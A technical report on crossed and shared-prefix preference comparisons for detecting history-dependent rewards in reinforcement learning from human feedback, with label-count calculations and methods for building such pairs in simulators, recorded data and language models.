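The penalty has to be smaller than the effect of the key, or wandering wins after both prefixes. A penalty of half the effect works best. At a penalty of 0.2, the rate without the key is 45%, and it takes nearly 800 labels to show that this is below half. Since nobody knows the effect in advance, a designer will usually have to try a few penalties in a pilot.

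With some labelers, the designer can detect a prefix's effect only when it reverses the preference. For example, an AI judge that always gives the same answer to the same question shows which trajectory is better, but not by how much. If the treasure were worth 1.2 with the key and 0.2 without it, such a judge would choose the treasure after both prefixes, and the designer would see no difference. Adding a penalty of 0.7 to the treasure route would make the judge choose the treasure only after the prefix with the key.

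A reversal also matters for the agent that will be trained on the reward. With the mud, an agent at the fork should head for the treasure only if it has the key, so an agent that can't tell whether it has the key will choose wrongly in one of the two cases, whereas without the mud it loses nothing by always heading for the treasure.

### How many labels the test needs

The usual formula for the number of labels per prefix, for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the contrast, is

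$$n = \frac{7.85}{\Delta^2}\left[\frac{1}{p_1(1-p_1)} + \frac{1}{p_0(1-p_0)}\right]$$

The 7.85 is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$, where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With rates of 0.731 and 0.5, the bracket is 5.09 + 4, and $n$ is about 72. The next table covers other effects (calculated for this report, assuming independent labels and a 50% rate without the key).

| Effect of the key | Rate with the key | Labels per prefix |
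|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 27 |
| 1 | 73% | 72 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 260 |
| 0.25 | 56% | 1,010 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. The formula relies on an approximation that is poor for small samples, so 27 is only a rough estimate.

The test for an effect of 1 takes 144 labels in total, about as many as the four-clip method needs with direct comparisons and about a quarter of what it needs with reference clips. Random pairs of whole trajectories would need about 190 labels if one run in ten contained the key and then the treasure, and more if such runs were rarer. Their rarity doesn't affect a crossed comparison, because the designer includes these events deliberately. But the designer has to suspect that the key affects the reward before building the prefixes.

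The test needs more labels when labelers are imperfect. If they answer at random 10% of the time, it takes 89 labels per prefix. If they remember the key only 60% of the time and otherwise judge as if the agent had no key, it takes about 200.

Establishing a reversal takes more labels than detecting a contrast. With the mud on the treasure route, 67 labels per prefix are enough to show that the rates of 62% and 38% differ. Showing that the first is above half and the second is below half, with an 80% chance of succeeding at both, takes about 176 labels per prefix. It seems sensible to look for a contrast first and to collect the extra labels only after finding one.

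Collecting all these labels from one pair of prefixes would be a mistake. The two prefixes probably differ in more than the key, so the labels would show only that some difference between them matters.

### What cancelling the prefix saves

The same contrast can be measured by comparing across prefixes. Rearranging its terms gives

$$\Delta = [G(h_1a) - G(h_0a)] - [G(h_1b) - G(h_0b)]$$

Each of these comparisons uses two trajectories with the same continuation but different prefixes. The algebra is equivalent to that of shared-prefix comparisons, but the number of labels needed can be very different because the prefixes' own rewards no longer cancel within each comparison.

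A label from a comparison with preference rate $p$ carries information $p(1-p)$ about the log-odds. The number of labels needed for a given precision is inversely proportional to this information, which is highest at even odds, where it is 0.25. If one trajectory is worth 4 more than the other, labelers prefer it 98.2% of the time and the information is 0.018, so the designer needs 14 labels to learn about as much as from one label at even odds.

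Suppose the agent collects four coins worth 1 each on its way to the key and none on the route that misses it. Between trajectories with different prefixes, total reward differs by 5 if both continue to the treasure and by 4 if both wander. Labelers choose the trajectory with the key 99.3% of the time in the first comparison and 98.2% in the second. To detect the difference between these rates, the designer needs about 1,625 labels for each comparison, against 72 with shared prefixes. If labelers answer at random 10% of the time, these numbers rise to about 8,700 and 89, since a few random answers can hide the small gap between 98% and 99%.

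A large difference between the continuations is still a problem when they share a prefix. If the treasure route also had four coins and the wandering route had none, the rates would again be 99.3% and 98.2%. The continuations should therefore be as close in value as possible, apart from the event under test. The 0.5 penalty that produces a reversal also helps, because it keeps both rates near 50%.

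### What the key itself is worth

The cancellation has a price. If every pair splits at step 50, the labels contain no information about the value of anything that happened before step 50. Choose any number $c(h)$ for each prefix and add it to the total of every trajectory that begins with that prefix. Both trajectories in each pair gain the same amount, so every preference rate stays as it was. Here are two rewards that no such comparison can distinguish:

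| Trajectory | Harmless key | Dangerous key |
|---|---|---|
| Key, then treasure | 1 | −1 |
| Key, then wandering | 0 | −2 |
| No key, then treasure | 0 | 0 |
| No key, then wandering | 0 | 0 |

With either reward, labelers choose the treasure 73% of the time after the key and 50% of the time without it. Under the reward in the first column, the agent should fetch the key and use it. Under the second, fetching the key lowers the reward by 2 and makes the treasure worth only 1 more, so the agent should leave the key alone. A learning algorithm given only these labels will still assign the key some value, but that value will depend on details such as how the designer initialized the network and how long training lasted.

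The missing constants don't matter if the agent never chooses its prefix. When labelers compare two replies to the same prompt, the prompt is the shared prefix, and training doesn't require the value of each prompt if the language model can't choose its prompts. In a long conversation, the constants start to matter because the prefix includes the model's own earlier replies.

In a bridging comparison, labelers choose between two trajectories with different prefixes, such as the key followed by wandering and no key followed by wandering. They choose the first trajectory 50% of the time if the key is harmless and 12% of the time if it is dangerous, a difference large enough to detect with about 20 labels. Wandering is a good continuation because its value doesn't depend on the key, so the comparison measures only the value of the prefix.

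Drawing the comparisons as a graph makes it easy to see which ones a design needs to connect its trajectories. Each trajectory is a dot, and a line joins any two that labelers compare. With unlimited labels, each line determines the difference in value between the two trajectories it joins, and adding the differences along a path gives the difference between the trajectories at its ends. If no path connects two trajectories, the difference between them is unknown. The comparisons therefore determine all the values up to one constant if the graph is connected, and up to one constant per connected piece if it isn't.

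A crossed comparison has four dots and two lines, which form two pieces joined by a single bridge. With 20 prefixes there are 20 pieces, so the designer needs at least 19 bridges to join them all. The arrangement of the bridges affects precision. The figures here assume that every bridge uses the same continuation and is equally precise. If the designer compares each prefix with the next in a chain, the first and last prefixes are 19 bridges apart, and the standard error of the difference between them is $\sqrt{19} \approx 4.4$ times that of one bridge. If the designer instead compares every prefix with one central prefix, no two are more than two bridges apart, and the factor is at most $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$.

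Bridges lose the benefit of cancellation, so they can require many labels when prefixes differ greatly in value. To measure a difference of 4, going through one intermediate prefix, halfway between the two in value, takes about a third fewer labels than a direct comparison, despite needing two comparisons. If labelers answer at random 10% of the time, it takes about three-quarters fewer. Adding more intermediate prefixes raises the number of labels again, because the errors of the extra comparisons add up.

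A bridge can also be a shared-prefix comparison that splits earlier. For example, two trajectories might share their first 30 steps, after which one fetches the key, the other doesn't, and both end by wandering. Comparing them connects the two 50-step prefixes, and the reward from the first 30 steps still cancels. A designer can connect the whole graph without comparing wildly different trajectories by varying the splitting step and including some pairs that differ from the start.

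### Partial identification

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of gap, called partial identifiability, and works out exactly which reward functions remain possible under several kinds of data. It assumes Markov rewards, so its results apply to a history-dependent reward only after the designer adds the memory to the state.

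Comparisons of whole trajectories with Bradley–Terry noise determine the reward except for potential shaping and arbitrary rewards for steps that can never occur. Potential shaping changes how a total is split over the steps. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi$ at the starting state. Labelers compare trajectories that begin in different states, so preferences stay the same only if $\Phi$ has the same value in every starting state.

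If labelers only compare trajectories with the same starting state, each starting state can have its own value of $\Phi$. (This extension is original to this report.) The same is true of shared-prefix comparisons, where the end of the prefix is the starting state. These comparisons also don't constrain the reward for any step that occurs only in prefixes. Skalse and colleagues call this second kind of freedom a mask.

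Potential shaping never changes which policy is best, so a designer can usually ignore it, but a mask can change the best policy completely. In the table above, the reward that represents the key's danger is at a masked step.

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the designer wants to compute, which Skalse and colleagues describe as the application's tolerance. A designer who wants to find out whether the treasure's value depends on the past can tolerate unknown prefix constants, but one who wants to train an agent to decide for itself whether to fetch the key cannot.

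Skalse and colleagues also prove that if each of two data sources resolves an ambiguity that the other doesn't, combining them leaves strictly less ambiguity than either alone. This applies to crossed and bridging comparisons, because only the crossed comparison determines how much the key adds to the treasure, and only the bridge determines what the key is worth. The theorem assumes unlimited data. They leave to later work how much information a limited set of labels contains and what happens if labelers may compare only trajectories of certain lengths.

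### The same condition in economics

Economists asked whether the past changes preferences about the future long before anyone trained a reward model. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied people who choose between plans for consumption over an endless series of periods. His postulates include stationarity and the absence of complementarity between periods. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, state the first of these compactly. Let $\alpha x$ be the plan that consumes $\alpha$ now and then follows plan $x$, one period late. Stationarity requires that

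$$\alpha x \succeq \alpha y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad x \succeq y$$

for every $\alpha$, where $\succeq$ means "at least as good as". If two plans begin in the same way, a person can drop the shared beginning without changing the preference. It follows that replacing one shared beginning $\alpha$ with another, $\beta$, doesn't change it either, which is the condition that a reversal in a crossed comparison violates.

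Stationarity also requires preferences to stay the same when dropping the first period moves everything else forward by one period, which the crossed comparison doesn't test. People often violate this requirement. Someone may prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Bleichrodt and colleagues describe stationarity as the most critical empirical condition in Koopmans' model, and its violations led economists to alternatives such as hyperbolic discounting, in which impatience is greatest about the near future. A labeler with this kind of impatience would still pass the crossed test, because when the prefixes are equally long, each continuation starts at the same time after either one.

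Total value is a sum of separate rewards only if preferences meet a further condition besides independence from the past. A group of periods is separable if preferences about what happens within it don't depend on what happens outside it. In *The Structure of Utility Functions* (1968), the economist W. M. Gorman proved that if two separable groups overlap, and neither contains the other, then value is a sum of separate terms for the overlap and the two remainders. Independence from the past makes the periods from 2 onward a separable group, and also the periods from 3 onward, but the first group contains the second. Koopmans therefore needed a second axiom, under which trade-offs between periods 1 and 2 don't depend on later periods. That makes periods 1 and 2 a separable group, which overlaps the group from period 2 onward without either containing the other.

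Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, bring the question to reinforcement learning. Their running example is a crossed comparison in all but name, in which two routes from a starting state meet in one state and then divide again. They add a memorylessness axiom to the standard axioms of expected utility. It requires that, for any trajectory ending in a state, the preference between two continuations from that state is the same with the trajectory in front of them as without it. The continuations may be gambles over several outcomes. They prove that such preferences have the form

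$$u(t \cdot \tau) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau)$$

where $t$ is a single step, $\tau$ is whatever follows it, and the multiplier $m(t)$ is positive. A memoryless preference can therefore depend on the past to some extent. A step that starts a bonus round, for example, could double every later reward. If $m(h)$ is the product of the multipliers in prefix $h$, the interaction contrast is

$$\Delta = [m(h_1) - m(h_0)]\,[u(a) - u(b)]$$

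This can differ from 0, but the preference between the continuations can't reverse, because both multipliers are positive. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, to get the ordinary sum of rewards, where every multiplier equals 1. Additivity involves comparing gambles whose branches have different beginnings. The log-odds in a crossed comparison measure the size of a preference, so the designer can test additivity without asking labelers about gambles.

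| Result of the crossed comparison | Memorylessness | Additivity |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | Not contradicted | Not contradicted |
| Different rates, same majority | Not contradicted | Violated |
| Majority reverses | Violated | Violated |

The table assumes that labelers are equally careful after both prefixes. The middle row matters because Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that, under memorylessness, some optimal policy depends only on the current state whenever the long-run totals are well defined. A designer who finds a contrast but no reversal may need a better reward model but not an agent with memory.

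The original key example, with rates of 73% and 50%, falls on the border between the last two rows. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) uses a memorylessness axiom under which an earlier event can either leave preferences about the future unchanged or make all futures equally good. Under this axiom, the 50% could mean that walking past the key makes everything afterwards worthless. The designer can easily check this by offering labelers another choice after the prefix without the key, such as a continuation with a coin against one without. If they prefer the coin, the future still matters to them, and the key must be connected specifically to the treasure.

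A habit is a familiar case in which the past changes preferences about the future. Rozen (2010), in *Foundations of Intrinsic Habit Formation*, gives axioms for people whose enjoyment depends on what they are used to. The axioms are based on the idea of weaning a person from a habit by compensating them. As a made-up example, suppose that to find a person's enjoyment of today's coffee, we subtract half of yesterday's cups from today's and take the square root. The person can have either four cups or three cups with a pastry worth 0.35. After a day without coffee, they choose the pastry option, which gives 2.08 against 2.00 for four cups. After a day with four cups, they choose four cups again, which gives 1.41 against 1.35 for the pastry option.

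In the habit example, each choice follows a single history. *History-dependent Preferences* (Dolgopolov, Karos and Lehrer, 2026) also lets people compare across histories, such as whether coffee after a week of tea is better than tea after a week of coffee. These comparisons resemble bridges, but they concern only the satisfaction of the moment. A labeler who compares whole trajectories also has to count how good the week of tea was.

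## Producing shared-prefix pairs in simulators, recorded data and language models

A crossed comparison needs two continuations that start in the same state, and a way to attach both to a second prefix. How hard this is depends on where the recordings come from. A simulator can return exactly to an earlier moment, while a designer who has only old recordings must look for runs that passed through the same state.

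### Two runs from one state

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had an expert compare two short runs that begin in the same state and follow different policies. The expert picks the run that looks more like the behavior they want. In the model, the expert has a target policy in mind and imagines what it would have done from that state. Let $d_1$ be the expected distance between the first run and the imagined one, adding up the differences in state and action at every step, and let $d_2$ be the same for the second run. The chance that the expert picks the first run is

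$$P = \Phi(d_2 - d_1)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which is S-shaped like the Bradley–Terry curve but steeper. If the first run is closer to the target by 1, the expert picks it 84% of the time. Because both runs start in the same state, the expert measures them against the same imagined behavior. The target policy chooses each action from the current state alone, so the model has no place for anything that happened before the runs began.

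The learner has to find the target policy from the answers. Wilson and colleagues tested this on four standard problems: swinging a two-link robot into a handstand, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, balancing a pole on a cart, and balancing a bicycle. The runs lasted 10 to 20 steps, except on the bicycle, where they lasted 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding. A program with a hand-designed target policy replaced the human expert and generated answers using the formula above, so the results don't show how well the formula describes people's answers.

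The learner found the target policy in all four problems, even with randomly chosen questions. With the car, however, 50 well-chosen questions worked as well as more than 500 random ones. To choose each question, the learner generated many candidate pairs and selected the one whose answer was expected to change its beliefs most. Random questions often paired runs that were hard to tell apart.

A trajectory is best cut at a point where different policies can still produce different runs. In the bicycle problem, the bicycle spirals out of control from most positions whatever the rider does, so two policies produce nearly the same run. Wilson and colleagues therefore started the runs close to balance. In the key example, the cut has to come after the key but early enough that the agent can still either reach the treasure zone or stay away from it.

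*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes a related method that compares single actions. A program starts from one state, takes an action, and then follows its current policy. It does the same with another action from the same state and compares the outcomes. Asking an expert directly which action is better is demanding, the paper notes, because the expert has to know where each one leads in the long run. If outcomes are random, the program can repeat the two runs and count how often each action wins. With ten repetitions, one action has to win at least nine for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

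Abdelkareem and colleagues also point out that Wilson and colleagues' distance formula works well only for states described by a few continuous numbers. Christiano's team replaced the formula with a learned reward and also dropped the common starting state.

### Why later work dropped the common start

Christiano and colleagues describe their queries as very similar to Wilson's, except that they don't assume the system can be put into any state. Wilson's method needs a simulator that accepts an arbitrary starting state, and a supply of sensible states to start from. In a task with many dimensions, a random state is one that no run would reach, and good behavior occupies only a small part of the possible states. Christiano's clips therefore usually begin in different states, which he and his colleagues say makes people's comparisons harder to interpret.

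The difficulty depends on how labelers judge clips. Suppose the treasure always gives a reward of 1. One clip starts beside the treasure zone and shows the agent walking in. The other starts in a closed corner from which the agent can't reach the treasure before the episode ends. Labelers who judge partial return prefer the first clip 73% of the time. Labelers who judge regret are indifferent, because the agent did as well as it could in both clips. An algorithm that assumes the wrong kind of labeler will misinterpret the answers. Starting both clips from the same state can remove this ambiguity.

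Christiano and colleagues' method worked despite this, even with labelers who knew nothing about the algorithm. Clips from different starting states are as valid as any others if the reward is Markov and labelers judge partial return. They are much less useful for detecting history dependence, because a preference between two such clips may come from the starting states, the behavior or earlier events that the clips don't show.

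### The same start without the same history

When two runs start from the same state, their shared prefix is what the agent did before that state. Labelers never see this prefix if the recordings begin at the cut. In the key example, one continuation from step 50 shows the treasure and the other shows wandering, and the footage of each is the same whether or not the agent took the key. Labelers who put the probability that it did at 0.4 choose the treasure 60% of the time after either prefix, so the interaction contrast is 0 however much the key matters.

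To test for history dependence, the designer must therefore show labelers the prefix. The designer can show two complete trajectories, or show the prefix once, followed by the two continuations. If a 100-step episode is cut in the middle, showing the prefix once means labelers watch 150 steps instead of 200, and they don't have to search the two beginnings for differences. But they may have forgotten more of the prefix by the time they watch the second continuation. Randomizing the order of the continuations keeps this from favoring either one.

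A caption takes even less time, but it can test only the events it mentions. Labelers may also infer that a key matters just because it is in the caption. Listing the same few events after every prefix, and marking which ones happened, reduces this problem.

### Saving and restoring a simulator

In a simulator, the designer runs the agent to step 50, saves everything the simulator keeps in memory, and produces one continuation. Restoring the saved state and taking different actions produces the other. (The requirements described here, and those for recorded data and random environments below, follow from the definitions in the previous section and don't come from a published source.)

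The saved state must include everything that affects later steps, including any velocities, timers or random-number generator state that the agent's observations don't show. To check this, the designer can restore the saved state twice, repeat the same actions each time, and confirm that the two runs match at every step.

For the second prefix, the agent has to reach the same state at the same step by another route. In the example, the state is only a position, so the agent can walk past the key and wait, if necessary, until step 50. A robot with many joints will rarely reach exactly the same posture and speed by two routes. Many simulators let the designer overwrite the state, which solves the problem but causes a small visible jump.

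The designer should then replay the recorded actions of each continuation instead of letting the agent choose again. An agent with a memory might act differently after the two prefixes, and labelers would be comparing different continuations. If the states still differ when the actions are the same, the prefix has changed the environment. For instance, the treasure zone might have a door that opens only for an agent with the key. The designer has found a dependence without asking labelers, but can't attach the treasure continuation to the prefix where the agent lacks the key.

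When the states do match, the designer can skip the replay and join the recordings. If 20 prefixes end in the same state where 10 continuations start, those 30 recordings can be combined into 200 complete trajectories. Each prefix allows 45 pairs of continuations, so there are 900 possible shared-prefix comparisons. These comparisons are far from independent, so the method saves simulation time but does not replace a varied set of runs.

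### Branching inside a learned model

Where no simulator exists, a program can learn to predict the result of each action and use those predictions to generate different continuations from the same state. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, trained a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. To choose actions, their agent predicts the outcomes of many action sequences from its current state, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, and refines them over several rounds. At one random moment in each episode, the program saves predicted runs from all the rounds, all starting from the same real state. It then picks the pairs whose comparison should give the most information about the reward.

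In a simple maze, the agent learned to reach the goal every time with 60 comparisons and 30 training runs in the real environment, while a method without a learned model needed 200 runs. These counts exclude preparation, which took 1,000 runs for the learned model and 150 for the other method. But the learned model can be reused for users with different preferences.

An error-free script answered the questions and skipped any pair whose rewards were too close, which Liu and colleagues meant to imitate people's difficulty with close calls. In a crossed comparison, this rule would discard the most important half of the data. Without the key, the treasure and wandering are both worth 0, so the script would skip every such pair and leave nothing to compare with the 73% found after the key. Labelers should have to choose, or a tie should count as half a vote for each side.

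Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, went further and learned to predict from recorded data, without access to the environment. Their program finds policies that could still be the best given the answers so far, and simulates the two whose comparison is most uncertain. It also avoids parts of the environment that the data cover poorly. The next table gives the number of comparisons needed to get within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale.

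| Task | Pairs from the recorded data | Pairs simulated in the learned model | Pairs from the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Simulated runner | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment (simulated) | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The recorded pairs in the table are the ones whose outcomes the reward model predicted with the least certainty. In the formal setup, every trajectory starts in the same initial state under all three methods, so the savings come from choosing better policies to compare, not from the shared start. For the sepsis task, Pace and colleagues mention another advantage: doctors can judge synthetic patients instead of real records.

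Bad predictions have to be paid for in labels. If $\epsilon$ is the acceptable loss and $\epsilon_T$ is the loss caused by prediction errors alone, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(\epsilon-\epsilon_T)^2}$$

With a target of 20 points, losing 10 to prediction errors makes the number four times as large as with perfect predictions. If the errors remove all 20, no finite number is enough under the formula.

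Prediction errors are less of a problem in a crossed comparison, provided that the designer simulates each continuation once and attaches the same footage to both prefixes. Any error then appears after both prefixes, so it can't produce a contrast under a Markov reward. Simulating the continuation separately after each prefix removes this protection. A simulated run may still show something impossible, such as the agent walking through a wall. Labelers can judge such a run, but we may learn little about real behavior from their answers.

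### Matching states in recorded data

A designer who has only recordings and doesn't want to train a predictive model can look for runs that pass through the same state at the same step. Joining the beginning of one run to the end of another at that point produces trajectories that share a prefix, although some of them never took place.

Exact matches quickly become rare as the state gets more detailed. If there are 1,000 runs and the agent is equally likely to be in any of 400 positions at step 50, about 1,250 pairs of runs match. If the state also includes the agent's speed in two directions, with ten equally likely levels each, only 12 or 13 pairs match. For a robot with a dozen joints there would be practically no matches, so the designer would have to accept near matches.

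Near matches can create a contrast where there is none. Suppose the treasure is worth 1 with or without the key. The designer takes one run in which the agent fetched the key and went to the treasure, and another in which it did neither, and swaps their second halves to get the other two trajectories. The original runs are smooth, while the two joined ones have a visible jump at step 50. If labelers dislike the jump as much as a loss of 0.25, they respond as follows:

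| Prefix | Total with treasure | Total with wandering | Labelers who choose the treasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 1 | −0.25 (jump) | 78% |
| No key | 0.75 (jump) | 0 | 68% |

The contrast is 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5, which a designer could mistake for an effect of the key. The bias always raises the contrast, because each continuation fits best with the prefix it came from. To avoid this, the designer can treat all four recordings alike by taking both continuations from other runs, so that every recording has a join, and covering each join with the same short blank.

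Some differences leave no visible jump. The agent in one recording may have been moving slightly faster at step 50, or its battery may have been lower, and labelers might react to the effects later in the continuation. If the designer attaches the same footage to both prefixes, such differences can't affect a Markov reward. They matter when each prefix keeps its own version of the continuation, because the two versions may differ in value for reasons unrelated to the key.

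Recordings also limit which combinations a designer can find. If no recorded agent went near the treasure without the key, the designer has to take the treasure continuation from runs with the key.

### When the environment is random

In a random environment, repeating the agent's actions doesn't repeat the continuation. If wind pushes the agent, the same moves may take it into the treasure zone after one prefix and past it after the other. In a simulator, the designer can reset the random-number generator at the cut so that both prefixes are followed by the same gusts. Starting both episodes with the same seed isn't enough, because the two prefixes may have used different numbers of random draws by step 50.

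Joining recordings also works here. If two prefixes end in exactly the same state and the future depends only on that state, a continuation recorded after one could equally well have followed the other.

Otherwise, the designer has to sample new continuations for every question and compare averages. For a Markov reward, the expected preference rate is still the same after both prefixes if the agent acts on the current state alone, so the test remains valid. But random variation between the continuations makes it weaker. Suppose that luck adds 2 to the difference between the continuations or subtracts 2 from it, with equal probability. After the key, the difference is 3 or −1 instead of 1, and labelers choose the treasure 95% or 27% of the time. The average is 61%, or log-odds of 0.45. Without the key, the average is still 50%, so the contrast in log-odds shrinks from 1 to 0.45, and detecting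 it takes about 320 labels per prefix instead of 72.

Real-world robots have most of these problems. Someone has to put the objects back by hand, so the starts match only approximately, and friction and sensor noise make every run slightly different.

### Continuing one text in several ways

With a language model, the designer can save the state by keeping the text. Sampling the model twice from the same text gives two continuations with an identical prefix, and only the new words have to be generated. This is why pairs of replies to one prompt are common in language model training.

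A crossed comparison needs more care, because if the state is the entire text, two different texts are never in the same state. The designer has to decide what a reward without memory would depend on, such as the latest question and the reply. The two prefixes can differ in earlier messages but must end with the same question. For example, a user starts one conversation by mentioning that she is a vegetarian and the other by mentioning that she has just moved house. Both conversations end with the same request for a dinner recipe, and labelers compare a chicken recipe with a lentil recipe. A reward that depends only on the latest question and the reply predicts the same preference in both conversations.

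The designer should paste the same two replies into both conversations. If the model wrote new ones, it would probably offer the vegetarian two meatless recipes, and labelers would compare different replies in each conversation. The replies must also make sense in both places, so they can't include phrases like "since you don't eat meat". When the model uses tools, the state also includes files and databases, and the designer must restore any that the model has changed.

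### Prefixes labeled by how often they lead to a solution

Researchers have mostly used branching text for credit assignment. In mathematics, a program can supply the labels by checking the final answer. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, measure how much the beginning of a solution helps by giving it to six small language models and having each finish it eight times. The gain of a prefix is the share of correct answers with it minus the same models' share without it. A prefix that raises the share from 30% to 50% has a gain of 20 percentage points.

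They cut about 20,000 solutions at points between 10% and 90% of their length and generated 6.72 million continuations to estimate the gains. From these they built 280,000 pairs of prefixes. Some pairs come from one solution cut at two neighboring points, so the longer prefix contains the shorter one, and the label shows whether the extra steps helped. Other pairs come from two solutions to the same problem, with lengths that differ by at most 5% to keep the model from learning to prefer longer text. They left out pairs on which the small models disagreed too much, but kept clear ties with a target of 50%.

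A model trained on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula can score unfinished solutions. In a search that started with 100 candidates per problem, its scores helped a small language model solve 78.0% of MATH500 problems, compared with 74.6% for the best alternative. Zhou and colleagues also used the change in score from one prefix to the next as a reward for the steps in between. Adding this to a reward for correct answers raised average accuracy after training from 55.2% to 58.1%.

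These pairs measure the value of a prefix averaged over the small models' continuations, which is the quantity a bridging comparison supplies. Each prefix gets its own freshly sampled continuations, so the pairs don't cross continuations with prefixes.

The same method could produce a crossed comparison. A designer would attach the same two alternative next steps to each of two prefixes and measure how often the small models solve the problem from each of the four texts. This would take many more samples than the dataset's 48 continuations per text, which are likely to reveal only a contrast of about 40 percentage points or more. Detecting a contrast of 10 points requires about 780 continuations per text. (Both figures are calculated for this report and assume independent samples, solution rates near 50%, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection.) The result would measure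 only how well the small models can use a step after each prefix, which may differ from how much a person would value it.

### Trees of repairs

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VeruSteer*, branch at every decision instead of at a few chosen points. They study program repair with Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust code. When a check fails, Verus may report several types of error, and an automatic repair system has to choose which to work on first. The two repair systems used in the study, AutoVerus and VeruSAGE, follow a fixed priority order, while StarVerus has a language model plan the order from the program and its errors. Jiang and colleagues start a branch for each reported type, let a language model attempt the repair, run Verus again, and branch again on the remaining errors, for up to five rounds.

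This produced 3,224 trees from 684 tasks, but only 718 of the trees contain more than one path. Any two paths in a tree begin with the same program, and many share several rounds of repair before they diverge. A path that ends in a verified program ranks above one that doesn't. If both paths succeed, the shorter one ranks higher. If both fail, the one with more verified proof obligations ranks higher, and ties go to the one with fewer remaining errors. The training trees gave 18,885 pairs, which were used to train a small network to choose the next error to repair.

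On 1,270 test trees, the network's choices led to 194 verified programs, compared with 185 for the fixed priorities. The network succeeded on 12 trees where the fixed priorities failed, and the reverse happened on 3. The test followed branches already stored in the trees, so it required no new repairs.

They found that, among states where Verus reported both a failed assertion and a possible arithmetic overflow, repairing the overflow first was best in 361 and repairing the assertion first was best in 276. This resembles a reversal in a crossed comparison, but the programs differed between states as well as the histories, so it doesn't show that earlier repairs matter once the current program is known. Chance also affects these counts, because the trees contain only one attempt at each repair and the language model might have done better or worse on another try.

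Like the prefix pairs of Zhou and colleagues, these comparisons are designed to find out which choices deserve credit, and they don't place the same continuations after different prefixes. But the trees do contain suitable prefixes. When the system rejects every attempted repair in a round, the program doesn't change, so two failed attempts on different errors lead to the same program in the same round, with different histories. A designer could attach the same two later repairs to both histories. Which attempt failed would not affect whether the final program passes verification, but a human reviewer who reads the whole record might still judge the later repairs differently.

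## Finding which earlier event matters

A crossed comparison can show that something in a prefix makes labelers choose the treasure 73% of the time instead of 50%, but it can't identify the cause. Further crossed comparisons can narrow it down.

### Halving the prefix

In the 50-step prefix where the agent takes the key at step 35, the designer divides the first 48 steps into eight blocks of six and makes two altered versions. One replaces blocks 5 to 8 with a neutral stretch, such as aimless wandering, and the other replaces blocks 1 to 4. Each replacement must last as long as the original stretch and end in the same state. Labelers then choose between treasure and wandering after each version. The version that still gives 73% contains the event, so the designer splits its unaltered half again and leaves the rest neutral.

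| Round | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps blocks 1–4: 50% | Keeps blocks 5–8: 73% |
| 2 | Keeps blocks 5–6: 73% | Keeps blocks 7–8: 50% |
| 3 | Keeps block 5: 50% | Keeps block 6: 73% |

The event is in block 6, which covers steps 31 to 36. At 72 labels per prefix, each round takes 144 labels, so the three rounds of the search take 432. Testing each of the 8 blocks separately, by comparing the original prefix with a version that lacks that block, takes 8 × 144 = 1,152 labels. With 32 blocks, the search takes 720 labels and separate tests take 4,608. The procedure and counts were worked out for this report, and they assume a single event with an effect of 1, independent labels, and a neutral stretch that doesn't change the treasure's value.

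Halving needs fewer labels than separate tests, but the difference is smaller if the separate tests share one set of labels on the original prefix, which reduces their total for eight blocks to 648. The separate tests can also run at the same time, whereas the rounds of halving must run one after another.

A neutral stretch doesn't have to be worth 0, because the reward earned during it cancels in the comparison. But it must not change the treasure's value, and a designer who doesn't yet know what matters can't be sure that it doesn't. Repeating the last round with a different neutral stretch checks this with little extra work.

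Even then, the designer knows only which block matters, not which event, because the agent may do more in block 6 than take the key. One more crossed comparison can settle whether taking the key matters if the agent follows exactly the same path in both prefixes but leaves the key on the floor in one of them.

### Two events that work together

Halving can fail if two events matter. Suppose the agent picks up a map at step 15, in block 3, and the treasure pays only an agent that has both the map and the key. Neither half of the prefix is then enough. Or suppose the agent picks up one key at step 15 and another at step 35, and either will do. Then each half is enough. The first round looks different in each case:

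| What the treasure requires | Rate with blocks 1–4 kept | Rate with blocks 5–8 kept |
|---|---|---|
| The key at step 35 | 50% | 73% |
| Both the map and the key | 50% | 50% |
| Either of two keys | 73% | 73% |
| Nothing, but two events add 0.5 each | 62% | 62% |

If the treasure requires both the map and the key, a designer who replaces only the first half would miss the key. The preference would disappear, so the designer would search only that half and find the map.

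To find both the map and the key, the designer keeps one half intact and searches the other by repeated halving. With blocks 5 to 8 intact, the designer finds the map in two rounds, then keeps the map's block intact and finds the key in two more. If there are two interchangeable keys, the designer makes one half neutral instead of intact and finds the key in the other half in two rounds, then swaps the halves' roles and finds the second key in two more. Either search takes five rounds in all, or 720 labels.

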